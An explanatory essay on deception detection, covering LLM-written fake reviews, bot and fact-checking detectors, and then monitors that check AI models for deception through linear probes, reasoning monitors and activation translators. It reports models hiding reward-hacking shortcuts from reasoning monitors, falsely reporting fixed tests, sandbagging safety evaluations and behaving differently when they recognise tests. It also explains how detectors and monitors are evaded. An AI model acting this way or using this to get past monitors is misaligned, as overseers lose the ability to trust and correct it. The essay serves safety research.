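A shop can also look for groups of reviews that seem coordinated. *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents FraudSquad, a detector that uses both the text of reviews and the links between them. It links two reviews if the same user wrote both, or if they concern the same product and either give it the same star rating or appeared in the same month. BERT, a small language model, turns each review's text into numbers. FraudSquad then combines these numbers with those of the reviews linked to it, giving some more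 weight than others, and estimates the probability that the review is fake.

The team built three datasets, each combining 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022 with about 2,500 fakes written by a different language model, and labelled 1% of the reviews for training. When FraudSquad flagged the most suspicious 3%, it caught 96 to 99% of the fakes, and 89 to 92% of its flags were correct. Only 2.8% of the reviews were fake, so at most about 93% of the flags could have been correct.

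The researchers simulated the posting behaviour, however, in a way that produced the kind of pattern FraudSquad detects. Each target product received about five fake five-star reviews within five days of its first real review. The fakes came from hijacked accounts that posted two each. A scammer could instead spread the reviews over a year and mix in some four-star ratings.

FraudSquad did much worse on real hotel reviews from Yelp, where it caught 38% of the suspicious ones with a precision of 34%. The test was hard in other ways, because 1% of the Yelp data is only about 59 labelled reviews and the labels came from Yelp's own filter. On manipulated posts from a Chinese question-and-answer site, it caught 88%, the highest share possible at its threshold.

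FraudSquad still detected machine-written fakes reasonably well from the text alone after the team removed its network. The network helped most with human-written fakes. This may be because all the honest Amazon reviews date from 2022, when almost nobody wrote reviews with a language model, so the text part could catch machine-written fakes just by recognising machine writing. If honest customers also used language models, the network would probably matter more.

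### How much other signals recover after rewriting

The most direct test of how much signals other than wording help would run detectors on one set of deceptive messages, with and without the senders' records, before and after a language model rewrites the text. Few researchers have done anything close to this, and none of these review or email studies does it fully. Mail providers and review sites have the necessary data but rarely publish how much deception they miss. Microsoft, for example, describes the signals its email filter uses but not how much each one adds.

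Liu, Teoh and colleagues had GPT-4o reorder the parts of 500 SpearMail emails and move the link. PiMRef caught 81.0% of the altered emails, about 5 percentage points less than on the whole collection, while the GPT-4 detector caught 47.6%, about 28 points less.

The closest match is a study of automated accounts on Twitter. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, had Llama 2 rewrite the bots' posts and choose accounts for the bots to follow or unfollow. They then ran existing detectors on the same accounts, with these accuracies:

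| Change to the bots | Detector without the network | Detector with the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Posts rewritten to sound genuine | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Posts rewritten using a classifier's scores | 65.0% | 72.2% |
| Different accounts followed | Not affected | 59.6% |
| Posts rewritten with scores and different accounts followed | 65.0% | 57.1% |

Under the strongest rewriting, the detector without the network lost 10.5 points and the one with the network lost 1.5, about 86% less. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, the losses were 10.6 and 3.5 points, the second about 67% smaller. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so these percentages only roughly measure the network's contribution.

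The advantage disappeared once the bots also changed whom they followed, which a bot's owner can do for free. The language model only had to suggest which accounts would make the bot look human. Feng and colleagues regard an account's creation date and follower count as much harder for a language model to manipulate. A network signal is therefore stronger when it depends on other people's actions, such as following the account, than when the deceiver controls it.

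### Checking news against evidence

A detector can check a news story against other reports of the same event. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, tested how well this check withstands repeated rewriting. They had GPT-4o add believable factual errors to 431 NBC News stories from March 2024. In each round, a detector with access to a news archive explained what made the story implausible, and GPT-4o revised the story to answer those objections. The final test used 402 true stories and their false versions.

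These are GPT-4o's AUROC scores as a detector:

| Evidence available | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| Archive of 811,000 articles | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Google search | 93.1 | 86.1 |

Without evidence, the detector ended up no better than guessing. The detector that searched the archive did much better at first but lost the most accuracy, probably because the rewriting targeted it. The detector that used Google lost less, but the attack never used Google's results, so a writer who adapted to them might still succeed. Ma and colleagues searched the same archive, and the retrieved articles also helped their trained detector.

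In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a story about low turnout in Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over compulsory headscarves. It first moved the election to Saudi Arabia, which has no elected parliament, and the detector rated this version 2 out of 10 for plausibility. By the fifth round, the election was back in Iran but on the wrong day, and the story said the protests had followed a building's collapse. The detector noted both discrepancies in its explanation but gave them too little weight, rating the story 9.17. People with access to Google judged 99 of 100 final-round stories correctly.

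Breaking news is harder because the evidence may not exist yet. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date the web pages supplied with 2,513 claims in a fact-checking benchmark. For 54% of the claims, they could not date any page to before the claim. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, was right about 75.3% of the claims without evidence, 78.2% with only pages from before each claim, and 84.4% with all the pages. About two thirds of the improvement from evidence therefore came from pages that a fact-checker might not have had at the time.

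That share is probably too high, because the researchers excluded pages they couldn't date. Of the pages with a reliable date, only 19% appeared after the claim. Among claims with some earlier evidence, adding the other pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points. In a second benchmark, where nearly all the evidence predated the claims, adding them made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues' detector may also have used some later reports, since a Google search run after March 2024 can return them.

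Language models can also memorise how old news stories turned out. When Lu and Setiawan hid names, places and dates, and gave Qwen no evidence, the share of true claims it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. A model that predated the events showed no such fall. Tests on old claims can therefore overstate how well a fact-checking model would do on new ones.

The evidence can also be fake. Some detectors judge a social media post partly by the comments under it, and *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection* (2024) describes how a language model can rephrase those comments or invent new ones. The comments are then no more reliable than the post's own wording. Planting false reports in several established newspapers would be much harder.

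### One stolen account can pass several checks

A deceiver has to spend money on purchases and time on ageing domains and accounts, and a language model does little to reduce either. But these signals can all fail at once. An email from a hijacked business account comes from the right server and an old domain, and it carries a valid signature. If the email claims to come from that business, PiMRef finds no contradiction either. Adding up the detection rates of separate checks would therefore overstate their combined protection.

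How hard it is to hijack an account also depends partly on wording, because phishing is one way to steal passwords. If better-written emails fool more people, they also give attackers more accounts with good records. Filters then need signals that change when someone else takes over an account, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or a sudden request to pay into a new bank account.

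## What the record implies for monitors of AI systems' own deception

In every case covered so far, a person wanted to deceive someone, and a language model at most wrote the text. A model can also mislead its own developer or user. For example, a coding agent may report that it fixed a bug when it only deleted the test that exposed it. AI companies try to catch this with monitors, which check a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of deception and often other misconduct.

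The record of text detectors suggests that monitors could lose accuracy in two ways. A new model may behave differently from the models its monitors were tuned on, much as GPT-5's abstracts differed from those that older AI-text detectors had learned to recognise. And if developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, just as a spammer rewrites an email until it gets past the filter.

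But a developer, unlike a mail provider, can access the model's internals, have the model generate thousands of labelled examples, and test a monitor again before releasing the model. It can also decide whether training ever uses the monitor's verdicts, whereas a phisher can always find out which emails arrived. The developer's main disadvantage is in labelling deception correctly. An investigator can usually establish that an email was phishing, but showing that a model's false statement was deceptive and not just a mistake is much harder.

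The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers. It multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b to get a score:

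s = w·h + b

The developer fits w and b to labelled examples of honest and deceptive responses, then flags any response whose average score is above a threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in the simple fake-review classifiers that gave every word a weight, but the numbers come from inside the model that wrote the text.

Monitoring a model's activations could help where the text alone can't, because an honest mistake and a lie may use exactly the same words. The activations may still differ if only the lying model had information that contradicted the claim.

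In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained probes on simple material from Llama 3.3 70B. In one training set, instructions told the model to be honest or deceptive, and in the other, the model responded to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the best probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

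The probe was trained on simple lies and tested on more elaborate ones, and it did far better than text classifiers usually do when they move between collections of human lies. However, all the lies came from one model. The 1% false alarm rate comes from chat unrelated to deception, so the rate may be higher for honest answers in a conversation about fraud. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

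When deception is rare, even a 1% false alarm rate makes most flags wrong, but a second check can help. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 honest ones. If the second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 deceptive and 100 honest responses remain, few enough for people to read.

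OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human review. This layering reduces the work of review, but a deceptive response that the probes miss won't reach the later stages unless something else flags it.

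### From one kind of lie to another

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, is a harder test of transfer. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses by four open models, in seven datasets. The datasets differ in why the model lies and in whether the lie is about the world or about the model itself. The researchers tested three detection techniques, some using only text and others using the model's internals. All three failed systematically on certain kinds of lie, especially when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied.

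That result is awkward for probes, because access to activations should help most in those cases. The probe may not be using necessary information that the activations contain. In a simplified example with invented figures, only two of the numbers in the activations matter. The first rises when a conversation concerns deception, and the second rises when the model writes something that conflicts with information it has. The probe adds the two numbers and flags any total above 2.5.

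| Response | First number | Second number | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Lie that the prompt asked for | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Unprompted lie about the weather | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Honest summary of a fraud trial | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

If the training data contain only responses like the first two, both numbers rise together and either would work as a sign of lying. The probe looks perfect until someone tests it on responses like the last two. Adding such responses to the training data would shift the weight to the second number, but the developer first needs unprompted lies with reliable labels.

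Real models contain many such signs that a probe could use. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish honest arguments about factual questions from deceptive ones, which supported plausible but wrong answers. To count the directions that carried this information, they repeatedly found one, removed it from the activations and searched for another. Removing a direction w of length 1 replaces the activation h with h − (w·h)w, which has no component along w for the old probe to measure. They found about 20 usable directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in the larger Qwen and DeepSeek models.

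This redundancy could make monitoring more robust, because a model that no longer shows one sign of deception may still show dozens of others. But it also gives a probe many ways to fit its training examples, and only some of them may work on a different kind of lie. Some of the directions may not concern deceit. For example, an argument for a wrong answer is likely to be weaker than one for a right answer, so a probe could learn to detect weak arguments instead of deceit.

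By 2026, researchers were also training probes to detect misconduct that doesn't always involve a false statement, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training or testing through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of such shortcuts, and probes that detect it quickly enough to use in real time. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A probe that detects reward hacking well may not detect lies well, since a model can take a shortcut and then describe it honestly.

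### A new model needs a new probe

An AI-text detector last updated for GPT-4 still produces a verdict on GPT-5's text, though a worthless one. A probe is tied more closely to one model because its weights refer to particular positions in that model's activations. In a separately trained model, those positions represent something else, if they exist at all. The developer therefore has to train a new probe, which makes this kind of failure hard to overlook. A probe is more likely to fail unnoticed after a small update to an existing model, when it still fits but the activations may have shifted.

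Retraining should be easier for an AI developer than for a company that sells AI-text detectors, because the developer has the new model before anyone else and can give it the same prompts that produced the old training examples. This resembles the most favourable condition in the experiment on scientific abstracts, where detectors trained on text from each model version caught nearly all of that version's text.

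The same method works better on some models than on others, though. Boxo and colleagues found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, were right 70 to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason at length. In these experiments, the more capable models were easier to probe, contrary to the short-life view. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, however, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

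A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can be used on a new model unchanged, so it can get worse without anyone noticing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two signs that this is happening. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor can't flag a plan that the model never writes down, and retraining the monitor on the written reasoning won't fix that. AI-text detectors also failed on GPT-5, but its text still contained plenty of evidence that a detector could learn to use.

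Testing before release helps only if the right test exists. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. A model with this ability could leave out whatever a monitor looks for. Nobody knew about the ability when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it came later.

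### Translating activations into words

Probes need labelled examples of deception, but some newer tools for reading activations don't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one from Anthropic. Its two parts start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

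A developer could build such a translator for each new model without first collecting examples of that model lying. Like test-time adaptation, the method learns from unlabelled material. It can also reveal problems that nobody had trained a probe to find. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. On a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with these descriptions than without them.

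Because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, a description could contain a false detail that happens to help the second part recover the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, which is practical in an investigation but less so for millions of conversations.

Anthropic builds production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers this approach tractable, whereas fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. He doesn't think the tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

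### What happens when training penalises the evidence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the model adapted to a penalty much as a spammer adapts to a filter. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts but was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

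The company's full safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, in a passage that Cheng quotes. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, these figures imply the following for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
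| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Counting suspicious terms would have suggested that the model's shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably increased. The detection rate of a monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would have dropped from 89% to 64%. That is a serious loss, though the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the change. The run was small and wasn't used to train any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

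This could happen without anyone trying to evade a monitor, because training makes behavior that scores better more likely, and reasoning without the incriminating words avoided the penalty. A training run can make far more attempts than the AI agent that defeated AI-text detectors, and each attempt gets a score, so training can put much more pressure on a monitor than any scammer puts on a spam filter.

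Developers can avoid most of this pressure by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade detection. But similar accidents happen elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points to a section of Anthropic's August 2026 report that covers reasoning the company had exposed to pressure from grading.

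A developer can also weaken a monitor just by using it to decide which model to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model. One is honest, eight deceive in ways the monitor catches, and one deceives in a way it misses. The monitor catches eight of the nine deceptive versions, but one of the two versions that pass is deceptive. A company that keeps training new versions until one passes should therefore have less confidence in the result than the monitor's detection rate suggests.

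Models also increasingly write about oversight itself. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario in front of the model. A model would need such reasoning to get around a monitor deliberately, though the company's researchers don't regard it as harmful in itself. They warn that it may not stay visible in what a model writes.

### Finding out whether a model meant to deceive

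When a developer tells a model to lie, the output can be labeled deceptive with nearly as much certainty as the labels used to train AI-text detectors. Labels are much less certain for the lies that matter most, which are those nobody asked the model to tell.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass when it skipped two. It may have lost track of them, produced the kind of sentence that usually ends such a report, or misrepresented its work to get a better score. Its written reasoning often doesn't show which of these happened, because it may contain only a note that it is time to summarise the work. If developers labelled every false report as deceptive, they would train a monitor to detect errors, but if they labelled only reports with an explicit plan to deceive, the monitor would learn to miss deception without one.

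Researchers can't simply get the missing labels from a model's activations. If they used one probe to decide which reports were deceptive and then tested a second probe against those labels, agreement might only mean that both probes relied on the same misleading sign. A better approach is for the developer to control what information the model has, for example by making sure it has read a test log. This still doesn't establish a motive, but it rules out some innocent explanations.

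For many purposes, a developer doesn't need to know an agent's motive for making a false claim. If the agent says all tests pass, a program can compare that claim with the log and flag any contradiction. This is like comparing an email's claimed sender with its actual domain, and a new model's writing style doesn't affect it. The check works less well for claims about the model itself, such as a denial that it knows how to do something, because there may be no log to check.

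Tests before release are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. How reassuring this is depends on how often the model took those tests for real situations. A model might, for example, deceive in 2% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests and never in those it does. If it recognises 90% of 1,000 tests, the chance that it deceives in none of the other 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it recognises 99%, only 10 tests remain and the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A better monitor wouldn't help in that case, because there would usually be no deception to find.

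### What an absence of alarms can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to establish more than that monitors have found little. It argues that severe misalignment of a pervasive kind, which would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, is very unlikely to exist without the company's knowledge. Misalignment here means behaviour or goals that differ from what the developer intended. The argument has four supports:

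- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experiments with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment
- the particular processes used to train the current models
- the results of the company's alignment assessment.

The first support has the same weakness as the good record that AI-text detectors had before GPT-5. Twenty earlier models without severe misalignment would still be statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 14% per model, even assuming that the models are independent and the company would have noticed the problem. Anthropic itself lists as limitations of its argument that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

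The evaluation organisation METR examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

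METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

It is hard to rule out misalignment by monitoring because a monitor with a low detection rate can miss many deceptive responses. If a monitor detects each deceptive response with probability t and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses all of N deceptive responses is (1 − t)^N. At a detection rate of 50%, the chance of missing all of five is about 3%, so an absence of alarms would be good evidence that there were fewer than five. At a detection rate of 5%, the chance of missing all five is 77%, and it would take 59 deceptive responses to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%. If the monitor can't detect a certain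 kind of deception at all, conversations without an alarm are not evidence against it, however many there are.

The developer therefore needs to know t for the kind of deception in question, but can measure it only on examples already identified as deceptive. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The recorded incidents are realistic but leave out any that went unnoticed, and the simulated attacks are limited to what someone thought of. The company also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal misconduct that its monitors missed if the auditors don't rely on the same signs as the monitors.

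METR's agreement rests on limited model capabilities, which are a temporary safeguard. A more capable model could do more harm with a deception that a monitor missed, even if the monitor's detection rate stayed the same.
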